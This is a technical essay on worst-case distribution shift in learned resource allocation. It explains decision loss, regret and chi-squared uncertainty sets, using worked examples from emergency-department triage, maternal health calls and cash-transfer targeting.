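# Searching for the worst-case distribution shift in learned resource allocation

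## What is a learned allocation policy, and how is a bad decision measured?

A learned allocation policy combines a predictive model with an optimisation step that uses the model's predictions to decide who receives a limited resource, such as a hospital bed, a cash payment or an hour of a caseworker's time. Organisations usually test such a policy on records of people they have already served, then apply it to people who may be different. A worst-case search looks, before deployment, for the population on which the policy would make its worst decisions. In *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift*, Ren, Byun and Wilder (2024) develop such a search for allocation problems and explain it mostly through the example of an emergency department.

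### Where such policies are in use

An emergency department often has more patients waiting than it can treat at once, so it has to decide who goes first. Most US departments sort patients with the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale on which level 1 means immediate treatment and level 5 means not urgent. Staff assign the levels largely by judgement. More than half of US patients end up at level 3, according to the 2021 review *Machine learning and artificial intelligence*, and the scale is not much help in choosing among them. A statistical model can instead predict each patient's probability of, say, needing intensive care, and the department can rank patients by it. Each day's patients then form one instance, meaning the group of people who compete for the resource at one time and place.

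Programmes of this kind already reach many people outside hospitals. In India, the non-profit ARMMAN sends recorded health messages to pregnant women and new mothers, and its health workers phone a limited number of them each week to keep them listening. A system called SAHELI has chosen whom to phone since April 2022. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system has reached more than 350,000 mothers. Cash transfers are another example. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least fifty low- and middle-income countries target social programmes with proxy means tests, which estimate a household's poverty from a short survey about things like its roof, whether it has a radio and how many children it has.

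Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also simulate two hypothetical programmes on real records. One targets poor households in Ethiopia, using a 2015 survey of 4,694 households. The other ranks German job seekers by their risk of staying unemployed for a year or more. Public employment services in several countries use predictive models to assess this risk, but in Germany caseworkers still assess it themselves.

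### From predictions to an allocation

Let X hold the features of everyone in an instance (age, vital signs, main complaint) and let Y hold their true outcomes, which nobody knows yet. In the simplest case yᵢ is 1 if person i needs the resource and 0 if not. The model m first produces a prediction for everyone:

Ŷ = m(X)

An optimiser then picks an allocation Z, in which zᵢ is 1 if person i receives the resource and 0 otherwise. It searches the set Φ of allocations that the budget permits and takes the one that would be worth most if the predictions were true:

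Z∗(Ŷ) = argmax f(Z, Ŷ), over all Z in Φ

The function f is the programme's objective, such as the number of people in need who receive help. The whole pipeline is usually called predict-then-optimise.

Two forms of the budget recur in this literature. In the **top-k** problem, there are k equal units and each person takes one or none. The objective is the sum of zᵢyᵢ, and the sum of the zᵢ may not exceed k. The solution is to sort people by prediction and serve the first k. SAHELI's last step is similar. Its model predicts each woman's chance of listening next week in four cases, depending on whether she listened this week and whether she gets a call. A formula converts the four probabilities into a priority score, and the women with the highest scores get the week's calls.

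In the **knapsack** problem, serving person i costs cᵢ, and the sum of cᵢzᵢ may not exceed the budget B. Ren and colleagues set each person's cost in proportion to years of education, to imitate a policymaker who wants to prioritise people with less schooling. Costs can change the allocation even when the predictions stay the same. Suppose the budget is 16. Person 1 costs 16 and has a predicted need of 0.6, while persons 2 and 3 cost 8 each and have predicted needs of 0.4 and 0.3. The optimiser serves persons 2 and 3, because their combined predicted need is 0.7. If all three cost the same and the budget covered only one of them, it would serve person 1.

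### Decision loss

Decision loss compares two allocations once the true outcomes are in. One is the allocation that the policy chose. The other is the allocation that the same optimiser would have chosen, under the same budget, had it started from Y instead of Ŷ. The difference in value between them is the regret:

regret = f(Z∗(Y), Y) − f(Z∗(Ŷ), Y)

Relative regret is the regret divided by f(Z∗(Y), Y), the best achievable value. It is 0% when no allocation could have done better and 100% when the policy achieved nothing. In the knapsack example, if A turns out to be the only person in need, the regret is 1 and the relative regret is 100%. Dividing by the best achievable value puts small and large instances on one scale. The ratio is undefined when nobody in the instance needs the resource; zero is the natural convention there, since every allocation is equally good.

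Regret excludes harm caused by scarcity. If thirty patients need a bed and there are only five beds, at least twenty-five go without under any policy, so a policy that gives all five beds to patients in need has zero regret.

More familiar measures of a model's quality, such as misclassification rate, squared error and cross-entropy (which penalises confident wrong probabilities most), are decision-blind. They add up the prediction errors for each person and ignore the decisions based on those predictions. Perfect predictions reduce all these losses to zero, along with regret. But real models make errors, and a decision-blind loss can then make their decisions look better or worse than they are.

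For example, suppose a department has two treatment places and four patients, with predicted needs of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Only the first two patients need treatment. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the model classes all four as not in need, which is wrong for two of them, so its accuracy is 50%. But the optimiser uses only the order of the predictions, so it gives both places to the patients who need them, and the regret is zero.

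Now take ten patients, one place, and a single patient in need. The model gives 0.4 to a patient who is fine, 0.35 to the one in need, and less to the other eight. At the 0.5 threshold it again classes everyone as not in need, so its accuracy is 90%. But the place goes to the wrong patient, so the policy achieves 0 where 1 was possible, and the relative regret is 100%. If the top-ranked patient had been absent, the same predictions for the other nine would have led to a perfect decision. The effect of an error on one person therefore depends on who else is competing for the place, and no sum of separate individual errors can capture that.

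Squared error has the same problem. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a decision-maker can take only one of two items, with true values of 2.5 and 3. The predictions (1.5, 3) and (2.5, 2) both have a squared error of 1. The first leads to the better item and a regret of 0, while the second leads to the worse item and a regret of 0.5. Predicting (0.5, 3) quadruples the squared error, but the regret is still 0.

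### Training for the decision

A model can be trained to reduce decision loss directly. Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017), in *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*, trace this idea to work by Bengio from nearly twenty years earlier, which tuned a model of financial prices on the returns of a hedging strategy that used it. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, built a training method around regret for problems with linear objectives. Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe (2018), in *Melding the Data-Decisions Pipeline*, extended the approach to combinatorial problems and called it decision-focused learning. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) points out that most methods since then have minimised average regret rather than its worst cases.

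A randomised field trial by Verma and colleagues gives some evidence that the choice of training loss matters. The researchers divided 9,000 women in the Indian programme into three equal groups. One group got no calls. In each of the other two, health workers phoned 300 women a week for six weeks. One group's calls followed a policy whose model was trained to predict accurately, and the other's followed a policy whose model was trained to produce good decisions. The outcome was the drop in weekly listening from its starting level, summed over the study. This total was 1,765 in the group without calls. The accuracy-trained policy prevented 10% of it (181), and the decision-focused policy prevented 31% (560).

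That is a large difference, but results in this programme vary between trials. In an earlier seven-week trial with 23,003 women, an accuracy-trained policy cut the drops by 32%. The trials differed in size and length, so the change from 32% to 10% has no single explanation, but it suggests caution in applying one trial's figure to the next group of women.

### What the objective leaves out

Regret is only as good a measure as the outcome Y and the objective f used to compute it. Many health systems choose patients for extra care by their predicted medical costs, because billing records contain costs and costs seem to rise with need. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses this as an example of how institutions end up predicting a proxy for the outcome they care about. A policy could have zero regret on cost and still pass over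 sick patients whose care has cost little.

Liu and colleagues also distinguish need from benefit. The person likely to fare worst without help is not always the person who would benefit most from it. If Y records need, a policy with zero regret selects the neediest people, which may not be the best use of the resource. Benefit is harder to measure because it requires each person's outcome both with and without the resource, and records contain only one of these outcomes.

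The choice of f can even reverse a conclusion. In the Ethiopian simulation, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues first counted the poor households that the programme reached. On that count, a small increase in the number of recipients tended to do far more good than a small increase in the share of households surveyed. When they switched to an objective that gives more weight to transfers the poorer the recipient is, surveying more households did more good than adding recipients across large parts of the range they examined. An evaluator who reports decision loss should therefore always state the objective.

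### Held-out evaluation and distribution shift

The standard way to test a predictive model is held-out evaluation, which means setting aside part of the data before training and measuring the average loss on it afterwards. Raita, Goto and colleagues (2019) did this in *Emergency department triage prediction of clinical outcomes using machine learning models*, using US survey data on emergency visits from 2007 to 2015. They trained four kinds of model on a random 70% of the visits, tested them on the other 30%, and compared them with the Emergency Severity Index.

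Averaging decision loss over held-out instances estimates an allocation policy's expected decision loss, but only for the population that supplied the data. A random split draws the training and test records from the same years and places. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues used random splits for Ethiopia. For Germany, they trained on records from 2010 and 2011 and tested on 86,692 cases from 2015, which is closer to what an employment office would face. A split by date still tests only the one change that occurred between those years.

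Distribution shift is the general term for a difference between the population a model was trained or tested on and the one it meets in use. It comes in several kinds:

- **Who arrives changes.** A nearby clinic closes and the emergency department sees more elderly patients, though a patient with given features is as likely to need a bed as before. Statisticians call this covariate shift.
- **The outcome becomes more or less common.** In a bad flu winter a larger share of patients need a bed, but those who need one have the same symptoms as last year's. This is label shift.
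- **Outcomes depend on features in a new way.** A new treatment, for example, may keep patients out of intensive care who would once have gone there. Concept shift is a common name for this.

Ren and colleagues also mention subpopulation shift, in which the mix of groups within a population changes. These groups are often unlabeled in the data.

These shifts affect a top-k policy in different ways. Under pure label shift, everyone's odds of needing the resource rise or fall by the same factor, so a ranking that was correct before remains correct. The predicted probabilities are now wrong, which a decision-blind loss such as cross-entropy penalizes. Expected regret can still change, because the number of people in need has changed relative to k. Concept shift can make the ranking itself wrong. Liu and colleagues describe how this happens when past records already contain the effects of an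 intervention. If a pilot scheme helped some of the people in the training data and then ended, a model that ignores the scheme will understate the risk of similar people afterwards. The opposite error can occur in criminal justice, where a model built on older records overstates risk after reforms lower rearrest rates.

A sepsis warning system made by the health-software company Epic shows how far a model's performance can fall short in new places. In an outside validation cited by Liu and colleagues, the system, which many hospitals use, missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all patients in hospital. These figures illustrate the risk of relying on a developer's own test results, although we can't tell from them which kind of shift was involved, if any, or how much the errors worsened decisions. To find such failures beforehand, an evaluator has to test the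 policy on populations other than the one in the data. These include the worst-case population, which is the one with the highest expected decision loss among all those within a stated limit.

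## What counts as the worst case, and how is it bounded?

The populations that the search may consider form the uncertainty set, Θ. Write P for a distribution over instances and DL for decision loss. The worst-case population is then

argmax E[DL(Y, m(X))], over all P in Θ, with (X, Y) drawn from P

The model m and the optimiser stay fixed, and only the population changes. The worst case depends on both the policy and Θ, and whoever chooses Θ decides which future populations count as possible.

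### Why the search needs a limit

*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives an example of a worst-case search with no limit on the shift. A model predicts whether a patient has a disease from the patient's age, whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test, and the test result if there is one. Doctors order the test more often for sick patients, so the model uses the order itself as evidence of disease. If testing rates can change freely, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. No hospital works like that, so a developer learns little from the model's loss there.

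Allocation policies have the same problem. Suppose person A in the data does not need the resource and person B does, but A has the higher prediction. If A and B each have half the probability and 40 arrivals drawn from them compete for ten places, more than 999 draws out of 1,000 will include at least ten copies of A. Those copies take every place and the copies of B get none, so the relative regret is 100%. Nearly every real model misranks at least one such pair, so an unlimited search would give nearly every model the same bad score.

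### Limits on the mix of people

Most methods start from the observed data, give each of the n people in it a probability of 1/n, and let the search change those probabilities by a limited amount. One common limit uses the chi-squared divergence. Let w be the ratio of a person's new probability to the old one. Then

χ²(Q, P) = E[(w − 1)²], with the average taken over the old population P

Suppose 20% of a department's patients are elderly, and that share doubles to 40% while the shares of all other patients shrink by the same proportion. The ratio w is 2 for the elderly and 0.75 for everyone else, so the chi-squared divergence is 0.2 × 1² + 0.8 × 0.25² = 0.25. A chi-squared ball of radius ρ contains every population whose divergence from the data is at most ρ.

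For a decision-blind loss such as classification error, the worst case in the ball has a simple upper bound. The change in average loss equals the average of (w − 1) times each person's deviation from the mean loss. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square sizes. This gives

worst-case loss ≤ average loss + √ρ × standard deviation of the loss

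The bound is exact as long as reaching it doesn't require giving anyone a negative probability. *Distributionally Robust Submodular Maximization* (Staib, Wilder and Jegelka, 2018) gives the precise condition. For a classifier that is wrong on 10% of people, the standard deviation of the error is 0.3, so at a radius of 0.25 the worst-case error rate is 0.10 + √0.25 × 0.3, or 25%. The added loss grows with the square root of the radius, so the first small shifts add the most loss for their size, and the radius has to quadruple for the added loss to double. *Worst-case sensitivity* (2020) derives the same square-root growth for smooth divergences in general.

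A radius of 0.25 is hard to explain to a hospital manager. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, use a limit with a plainer meaning: they consider every subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the data. Formally, Q belongs to the set if

P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′, for some a ≥ α and some other population Q′

The observed population is a mixture in which Q has a weight of at least α, so nobody's probability in Q can exceed 1/α times their probability in the observed population. To maximize the average loss, the search gives this maximum to the person with the highest loss, then to the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. This happens after exactly a share α of the people. The worst-case loss is therefore the average over the worst α of the data, known in finance as conditional value-at-risk. If ten people have losses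 of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and seven smaller values, the worst 20% subpopulation consists of the top two, with an average loss of 0.8.

These subpopulations all lie inside a chi-squared ball. The divergence can also be written as E[w²] − 1. Since w never exceeds 1/α and averages 1, E[w²] is at most 1/α, and so

χ² ≤ 1/α − 1

The worst subpopulation reaches this limit when it consists of exactly a share α of the data, with each person given the maximum weight. The radius is 1 when α is a half, 4 when it is a fifth and 19 when it is a twentieth. But the ball is larger than the set of subpopulations. With α at 20%, a group that makes up 1% of the data can grow to at most 5% of a subpopulation, but within a ball of radius 4 it can grow to about 21% of the new population. An evaluator worried about a sudden influx of one rare kind of patient may therefore prefer the ball.

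The evaluator must also choose which characteristics define a subpopulation. Li and colleagues call these the core attributes, Z, and average the loss among people with the same Z before taking the worst tail. If Z includes the true outcome as well as all the features, the search can pick out exactly the people the model got wrong. A classifier with a 20% error rate then has a worst 20% subpopulation in which every prediction is wrong, however good the model is by other standards. If Z is age and race, the search can only change the mix of ages and races. It still finds combinations that checking each attribute alone would miss. In data on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, Li and colleagues found that a model's error varied considerably between groups defined by both age and race.

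Both kinds of set only reweight people already in the data. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) makes this point for the related Kullback–Leibler divergence, which, like chi-squared, becomes infinite if a population includes a kind of person the data lack.

### Limits on particular changes

Limiting a shift to subpopulations of a moderate-sounding size can still allow an absurd shift. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020) let the user say which conditional distributions may change, such as the chance of a test given a patient's health, and hold the rest of the data distribution fixed. Thams and colleagues apply subpopulations of this kind to a simulated version of their testing example. Half the simulated patients are sick, and doctors test 27% of the healthy and 73% of the sick, leaving 27% of the sick untested. A search over conditional subpopulations smaller than 27% can select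 only tested healthy patients and untested sick ones, which again produces the hospital that tests only the healthy. An evaluator who picked 20% as a reasonable size would get this result.

Thams and colleagues instead describe each possible change with a few adjustable numbers and call the result a parametric robustness set. In the testing example, they add δ₀ to the log-odds of a test for healthy patients and δ₁ for sick ones. Both are zero at the original hospital. The limit applies to the length of the vector (δ₀, δ₁). With a limit of 2, a shift of equal size in opposite directions can raise testing among the healthy from 27% to about 60% and lower it among the sick from 73% to about 40%. Such a shift is still implausible, but a developer can see exactly what has changed and tighten the limit on either number separately.

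The drawback is that someone has to know beforehand which mechanisms might change. Thams and colleagues warn that the worst-case loss can be misleadingly low if the chosen shifts leave out an important one.

### Why limits on individuals are not enough

All these sets describe a population as a list of people, each with a probability, which leaves out two things that matter for an allocation policy.

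Patients with similar illnesses can arrive together. Suppose half of a department's days fall in flu season, when 80% of patients have a respiratory illness, and on the other days 20% do. Over the year the share is 50%. If an evaluator pools the records and draws 40 patients independently to simulate a day, more than 25 of them have a respiratory illness in only about 4% of draws. In the real department this happens on nearly every flu day, so on almost half of all days. Each record in the pool is correct, but drawing from them independently misrepresents which patients compete with each other.

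A change in the length of the flu season is also hard to express as a change in individual probabilities. If flu days go from 50% to 70% of the year, the overall share of respiratory patients rises from 50% to 62%. A search over individual probabilities could find that 62%, but it would spread the extra respiratory patients evenly over the year, whereas a longer flu season adds more crowded days.

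The other problem is that decision loss depends on who else is competing. People therefore have no individual decision losses for the search to sort by, so the "worst α of the people" is undefined.

The evaluator could instead treat whole days as the units, since each day has a decision loss, and the search could give more weight to days with high losses. But the search would then be limited to groups of patients who had actually come in together. A department with a year of records would have at most 365 such groups, and the evaluator could not test what would happen if Tuesday's patients had been somewhat older.

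### The two-level model

Ren and colleagues therefore allow shifts both between instances and among the people within each one. They describe the data as the result of two random steps:

1. Nature draws a hidden condition ξ for the instance, such as the amount of flu in the community that day.
2. Given ξ, the people in the instance arrive independently of one another, all from the same distribution.

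Patients on the same day can then resemble each other, because they share ξ. To justify the model, Ren and colleagues cite de Finetti's theorem, which guarantees that a suitable ξ exists if patients are exchangeable, meaning that the order they are listed in carries no information. Strictly, the theorem applies to groups that could grow without limit. A clinic that admits exactly 20 men and 20 women every day does not fit the model, since independent draws would sometimes produce 21 men. This is a minor worry for most emergency departments, but a programme with quotas should check whether the model fits.

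Nobody has to observe ξ. The people recorded in instance j stand in for the population that its hidden condition produces, and each starts with equal probability. The uncertainty set then has two parts:

- **Within each instance.** A new distribution Qⱼ over the people in instance j must lie within a radius ρ_ind of the observed one. Call this set Θⱼ.
- **Across instances.** A new distribution Q_ξ over the instances must lie within a radius ρ_ξ of the observed one, in which all instances are equally likely.

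To sample from a shifted population, one draws an instance j from Q_ξ and then draws nⱼ people from Qⱼ, with replacement. The full problem is nested:

maximise Σⱼ Q_ξ(j) × Vⱼ, over all allowed Q_ξ

where Vⱼ = the maximum of E[DL(Y, m(X))] over all Qⱼ in Θⱼ, with nⱼ people drawn independently from Qⱼ

Each Vⱼ can be worked out separately because the probability Q_ξ(j) that multiplies it is never negative. Once the Vⱼ are known, the outer problem is to reweight one number per instance, as with the individual losses above.

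The inner problem is much harder. The probability of drawing a particular group is the product of its members' probabilities, so the expected loss is a polynomial of degree nⱼ in those probabilities. With 40 people to draw from and 40 draws, the sum has 40⁴⁰ (about 10⁶⁴) terms, and the polynomial is not convex in general. Lam (2013) met the same difficulty in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, with problems such as the waiting time of the hundredth customer in a queue, where all customers come from the same uncertain distribution. Ren and colleagues use an approximate search for the inner problem.

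Even with both radii at zero, drawing 40 times with replacement from 40 people gives only about 25 different people on average, with some appearing two or three times. The search therefore starts from the expected loss over such resampled groups, which can differ from the loss on the group that actually came.

Other recent work on prediction also defines its sets using groups. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) describes a standard version that contains every mixture of a few known groups, in any proportions. Expected loss over a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so the worst mixture always consists of the single worst group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) adds shifts inside each group, so its set looks much like that of Ren and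 colleagues. But its purpose is to train predictive models, where each person's loss is calculated separately, so the product of probabilities that makes the allocation problem hard never appears.

### How small shifts compound

The radius within an instance limits how far the distribution for each person can shift. But the policy acts on the whole group, and a small shift for each person can produce a large shift in the distribution of a group of 40. For chi-squared divergence, we can calculate the size of the group's shift exactly.

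If people arrive independently, the probability ratio for a group is the product of its members' ratios, W = w₁ × w₂ × … × wₙ. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. Since the average of w² is 1 + χ² for one person, it follows that

1 + χ² of the whole group = (1 + χ² of one person)ⁿ

*A Complete Characterization of Tensorizable f-divergences* (Cruz, Calmon and Yu, 2026) states this product rule for a wider family of divergences that includes chi-squared. If each person's distribution moves by at most ρ, the distribution for a group of n people moves by at most (1 + ρ)ⁿ − 1.

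The earlier Cauchy–Schwarz argument now works for the decision loss of the group, which I will write as L. The change in expected loss is the average of (W − 1) times the deviation of L from its mean, where both averages are over unshifted groups. The root-mean-square size of W − 1 is at most √((1 + ρ)ⁿ − 1). So

worst-case E[L] ≤ baseline E[L] + √( ((1 + ρ)ⁿ − 1) × Var(L) )

With n = 40 and ρ = 0.01, (1.01)⁴⁰ is about 1.49, and the expected loss can rise by at most 0.70 standard deviations. If ρ is 0.1 instead, (1.1)⁴⁰ is about 45.3, and the limit is 6.65 standard deviations.

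Suppose relative regret averages 20% on unshifted groups, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. At a radius of 0.01, the worst case is at most about 30%. At 0.1, the formula gives about 120%, which is useless because relative regret can't exceed 100%. Yet neither shift looks dramatic for a single person. A radius of 0.01 lets a subgroup grow from 50% of the population to 55%, and a radius of 0.1 lets it grow to about 66%.

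The size of the instance matters just as much. With 400 people instead of 40, a radius of 0.01 already gives a limit of about 7.2 standard deviations. The same radius can therefore be strict for a small clinic and very loose for a national benefits programme.

All of these figures are upper limits, and the true worst case may be far lower. The Cauchy–Schwarz step allows any reweighting of whole groups, while the actual search must draw every member from the same Qⱼ. For example, if the loss adds up over people and the single-person bound is exact, the worst case rises by √(nρ) standard deviations, which is 0.63 at the smaller radius and 2.0 at the larger one. The general limit is close to this value at the smaller radius but more than three times as high at the larger one.

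Lam's work gives a more precise result for very small shifts, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The worst-case loss again grows with the square root of the radius, at a rate that depends on how much the group's expected loss changes when we learn who one of its members is. A policy that goes wrong only when particular people arrive together is less sensitive to these small shifts than the general bound suggests, because learning who one person is changes the expected loss only slightly.

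### What the radii of 40 and 6.25 mean

In their experiments, Ren and colleagues treat the 50 US states as instances of 40 people each. They set ρ₁ = nⱼ = 40 and ρ₂ = 6.25 to allow real shifts without leaving the search free to place weight anywhere. Since ρ₁ is tied to the number of people in an instance, it must be the radius within a state, and ρ₂ the radius across states.

Those numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how the divergence is scaled, and Cruz and colleagues note that the literature normalises it in different ways. Under the plain definition used so far, a radius of 40 would not limit the shift, because the most extreme shift possible among 40 people puts all the probability on one of them and has a divergence of 39.

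The appendix to the paper points to the answer. Ren and colleagues took the step that keeps the search inside the ball from the work of Staib and colleagues, who define the ball for n people or instances with probabilities p₁ to pₙ as

½ × Σᵢ (n pᵢ − 1)² ≤ ρ

This quantity is n/2 times the plain chi-squared divergence. Staib and colleagues also work out that spreading all the probability evenly over k of the n costs n(n − k)/(2k). From this we can find the smallest number of people or states that could receive all the weight in equal shares:

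| Radius | Applies to | Plain chi-squared | Scaling of Staib and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 people in a state | 1 person (no limit) | 14 people |
| 6.25 | 50 states | 7 states | 40 states |

The paper almost certainly uses the scaling of Staib and colleagues. That scaling comes with the borrowed step and makes both radii real limits, and under it 6.25 is exactly the value needed to drop ten of the 50 states. The paper doesn't include the formula, so the released code could use a different scale.

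On this reading, the two limits differ greatly in strength. In plain chi-squared terms, the radius across states is 0.25, so the outer step can raise the expected loss by at most half a standard deviation of the states' worst-case losses Vⱼ. This increase does not compound, because only one state is drawn at a time.

Within a state, the plain radius is 2, which lets the search discard almost two-thirds of the people and fill all 40 places in the group from the rest. The compounding formula gives a limit of √(3⁴⁰ − 1), or about 3.5 billion standard deviations, which is too large to offer any protection. An emergency department using a radius this large would be preparing for days when most of its usual kinds of patient do not come.

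## Why is the worst population for accuracy not the worst for decisions?

Two searches over the same uncertainty set can return very different populations if one maximises a decision-blind loss and the other decision loss. Ren and colleagues illustrate this with an emergency department that sees two types of patient and can treat only some of them. Outcomes for the first type are very noisy, but these patients almost never need intensive treatment. The second type has fairly predictable outcomes, but need varies a lot between patients.

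A search for the highest prediction error fills the population with patients of the first type. Hardly any of them need treatment, so any allocation is close to optimal. Decisions are harder on a day full of the second type, even though the model makes smaller errors on each patient, because the department must choose among similar patients, only some of whom need the treatment.

The argument depends on what the model predicts. If the outcome is "needs treatment" or "does not", patients who almost never need treatment are easy to predict, since a model can predict "no" every time. Predictions for these patients can be noisy only if the model predicts something finer than need or is badly wrong about them.

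Suppose the model predicts severity on a scale from 0 to 100, and treatment helps only patients above 80. First-type patients are spread evenly between 10 and 50, and the model predicts 30 for all of them, so the average squared error is about 133. Second-type patients are at either 75 or 85, and the model predicts 80, so the squared error is 25. A search for the highest squared error selects the first type, for whom the regret is always zero. But suppose ten second-type patients arrive, five of them at 85, and the department has five places. Their predictions are tied, so the department has to pick at random. On average it treats 2.5 of the five patients it could have helped, a relative regret of 50%.

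### Three people and one unit

A three-person example can be solved exactly. Persons a, b and c have predicted needs of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, but only b needs the resource. Two people arrive, each drawn independently from these three, so the same person can be drawn twice. There is one unit to give.

The unit goes to whoever has the higher prediction. If a and b arrive together, a gets it and b goes without, so the regret is 1. Every other pair has zero regret: b is served correctly when paired with c or with another copy of b, and in the remaining pairs nobody needs the unit. Since a and b can arrive in either order,

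expected regret = 2 × q_a × q_b

where q_a and q_b are the probabilities of drawing a and b. When all three people are equally likely, this is 2/9, or 0.222.

At the usual threshold of 0.5, the model misclassifies only a, so the error rate is q_a. The error rate is highest, at 100%, in a population made up entirely of a, but the regret there is zero.

We now limit both searches to a chi-squared ball of radius 0.125. For a loss that is an average over people, the worst case changes each person's probability in proportion to how far their loss is from the mean, as long as no probability reaches zero. *Computing lower expectations with respect to total variation distance and chi-squared divergence* (2026) derives the corresponding rule for the lowest average. The accuracy search therefore adds weight to a and takes it equally from b and c, which gives (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). The error rate rises from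 33% to 50%, but the regret rises only from 0.222 to 0.25.

The decision search maximizes the product q_a × q_b, which for a given total is largest when the two are equal, so it takes weight from c and splits it between a and b. It reaches (5/12, 5/12, 1/6), where the regret is 0.347 and the error rate is 42%, lower than in the population the accuracy search found. The accuracy search raised regret by only 0.028 of a possible 0.125. Searching on squared error or cross-entropy would have done little better, giving a regret of about 0.26, because a has by far the highest loss on those measures too.

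The general upper bound for groups, with two people and this radius, is about 0.436, so the true worst case lies well below it.

A larger radius makes the disagreement worse:

| Radius | Worst population for accuracy (a, b, c) | Its regret | Worst population for decisions (a, b, c) | Its regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.222 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.222 |
| 0.125 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.25 | 5/12, 5/12, 1/6 | 0.347 |
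| 0.5 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 0.222 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0.5 |

At a radius of 0.5, the accuracy search returns a population with the same regret as the original data. At larger radii, the population it returns as the worst case has lower regret than the original data. An evaluator who widened the search to be more cautious would wrongly become more confident in the policy's decisions. The gap can also be large on real data. In one of the census tasks of Ren and colleagues, the worst population for accuracy produced only 14% of the worst-case top-k loss.

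### Which errors change a decision

For a top-k policy with yes-or-no need, regret has a simple form. Count the units that went to people who didn't need them (wasted units) and the people in need who got nothing (missed people). Then

regret = the smaller of the two counts

because a wasted unit only costs something if a person in need could have had it. Counting classification errors at the same cut-off gives the sum of the two instead. A search can raise the sum by raising one count alone, which is what happens when the population fills up with copies of a. To raise the smaller count it must find a population with plenty of both.

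An error therefore matters when it reverses the order of two people on either side of the cut-off who differ in need, and its size matters much less. Raising c's prediction from 0.3 to 0.59 would change no allocation, but at 0.61, c would outrank b and get the unit whenever the two arrived together. With all three people equally likely, this would double the expected regret to 0.444.

*Multiple-Choice Secretary Problem with Predictions* (2026) uses a similar idea to measure errors when someone must accept or reject candidates one at a time using predicted values. The cut-off is the lowest predicted value on the shortlist. A shortlisted candidate counts as an error only if their true value is below the cut-off, and an excluded candidate only if theirs is above it. The measure still counts errors person by person, so it is stricter than regret. For example, if two copies of a arrive, the one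 who gets the unit counts as an error even though nobody better was available.

*Decision-Focused Sequential Experimental Design* (2026) describes a related measure, the distance to degeneracy, as the largest change in a prediction that leaves the decision unchanged. When a and b arrive together, their predictions are 0.3 apart, so the decision stays the same as long as neither prediction changes by more than 0.15. The decision is wrong in this case, so stability does not guarantee a correct decision.

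Elmachtoub and Grigas show that a model can predict costs badly and still lead to the right decisions. In their example, a decision-maker has to choose the cheaper of two roads, using one feature to predict each road's cost with a straight line. The least-squares lines follow the 20 data points closely but cross in the wrong place, which leads to the wrong choice over a range of feature values. Lines fitted to decision loss fit the data very poorly but lead to the right choice every time. A search that reweighted the 20 points by the second model's squared error could therefore report a very high loss without finding any bad decisions.

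The size of a shift is also a poor predictor of regret. In the three-person example, the population (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) is exactly as far from the data as the two that the searches found at radius 0.125, but its regret is only 0.125. *Deciding When to Decide* (Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu, 2026) gives a spatial example, in which a planner divides a city into two police zones with balanced demand. If demand grows by the same proportion everywhere, the old boundary remains the best one, although a statistical test would detect the change. If demand moves from one part of the city to another, the boundary may need to move. *Decision-Focused Optimal Transport* (Liu and Liu, 2026) measures the distance between two populations by regret itself. The distance is the least regret that keeping the old decisions could cause, over all the ways individuals could have changed from one population to the other. Barring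 ties, it is zero whenever the best mix of decisions is the same for both populations.

### Better predictions, worse rankings

Accuracy can also improve without the ranking improving, even when no one is searching for a bad case. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe, 2025) models a planner who tracks a group of people over time, such as tenants at risk of eviction. Each person has a fixed probability of failing in each period, and anyone who fails leaves the group. The planner sees a new signal about everyone who remains, such as whether they paid the rent, so individual predictions keep improving.

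The people at highest risk are the easiest to recognise, but they also leave first. Suppose equal numbers of tenants have monthly eviction risks of 60%, 15% and 10%. Comparing a 15% tenant with a 10% tenant is difficult, and at the start these pairs make up a third of all comparisons between tenants with different risks. After three months without help, they make up about 84%. Shirali and colleagues show that the ranking can keep improving only while the gain from another signal exceeds a term that grows with the variance in risk, and that this gain shrinks roughly as one over the number of periods. In a very unequal population, waiting for better predictions can therefore produce a worse ranking.

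This distribution shift might not show up in average accuracy at all. The result relies on a simplified model and approximations, so it shows that the effect can occur but not how common it is.

### When the two worst cases coincide

The two searches agree if people don't compete for resources. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that ordinary classification error is a special case of decision loss, with one yes-or-no decision per case and both kinds of mistake counted equally. Each person then has their own decision loss. If the department in the three-person example could treat everyone with a prediction above 0.5, the decision loss would be q_a and both searches would return (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). A screening programme that can follow up every person it flags comes close to this case if a needless follow-up is about as bad as a missed case.

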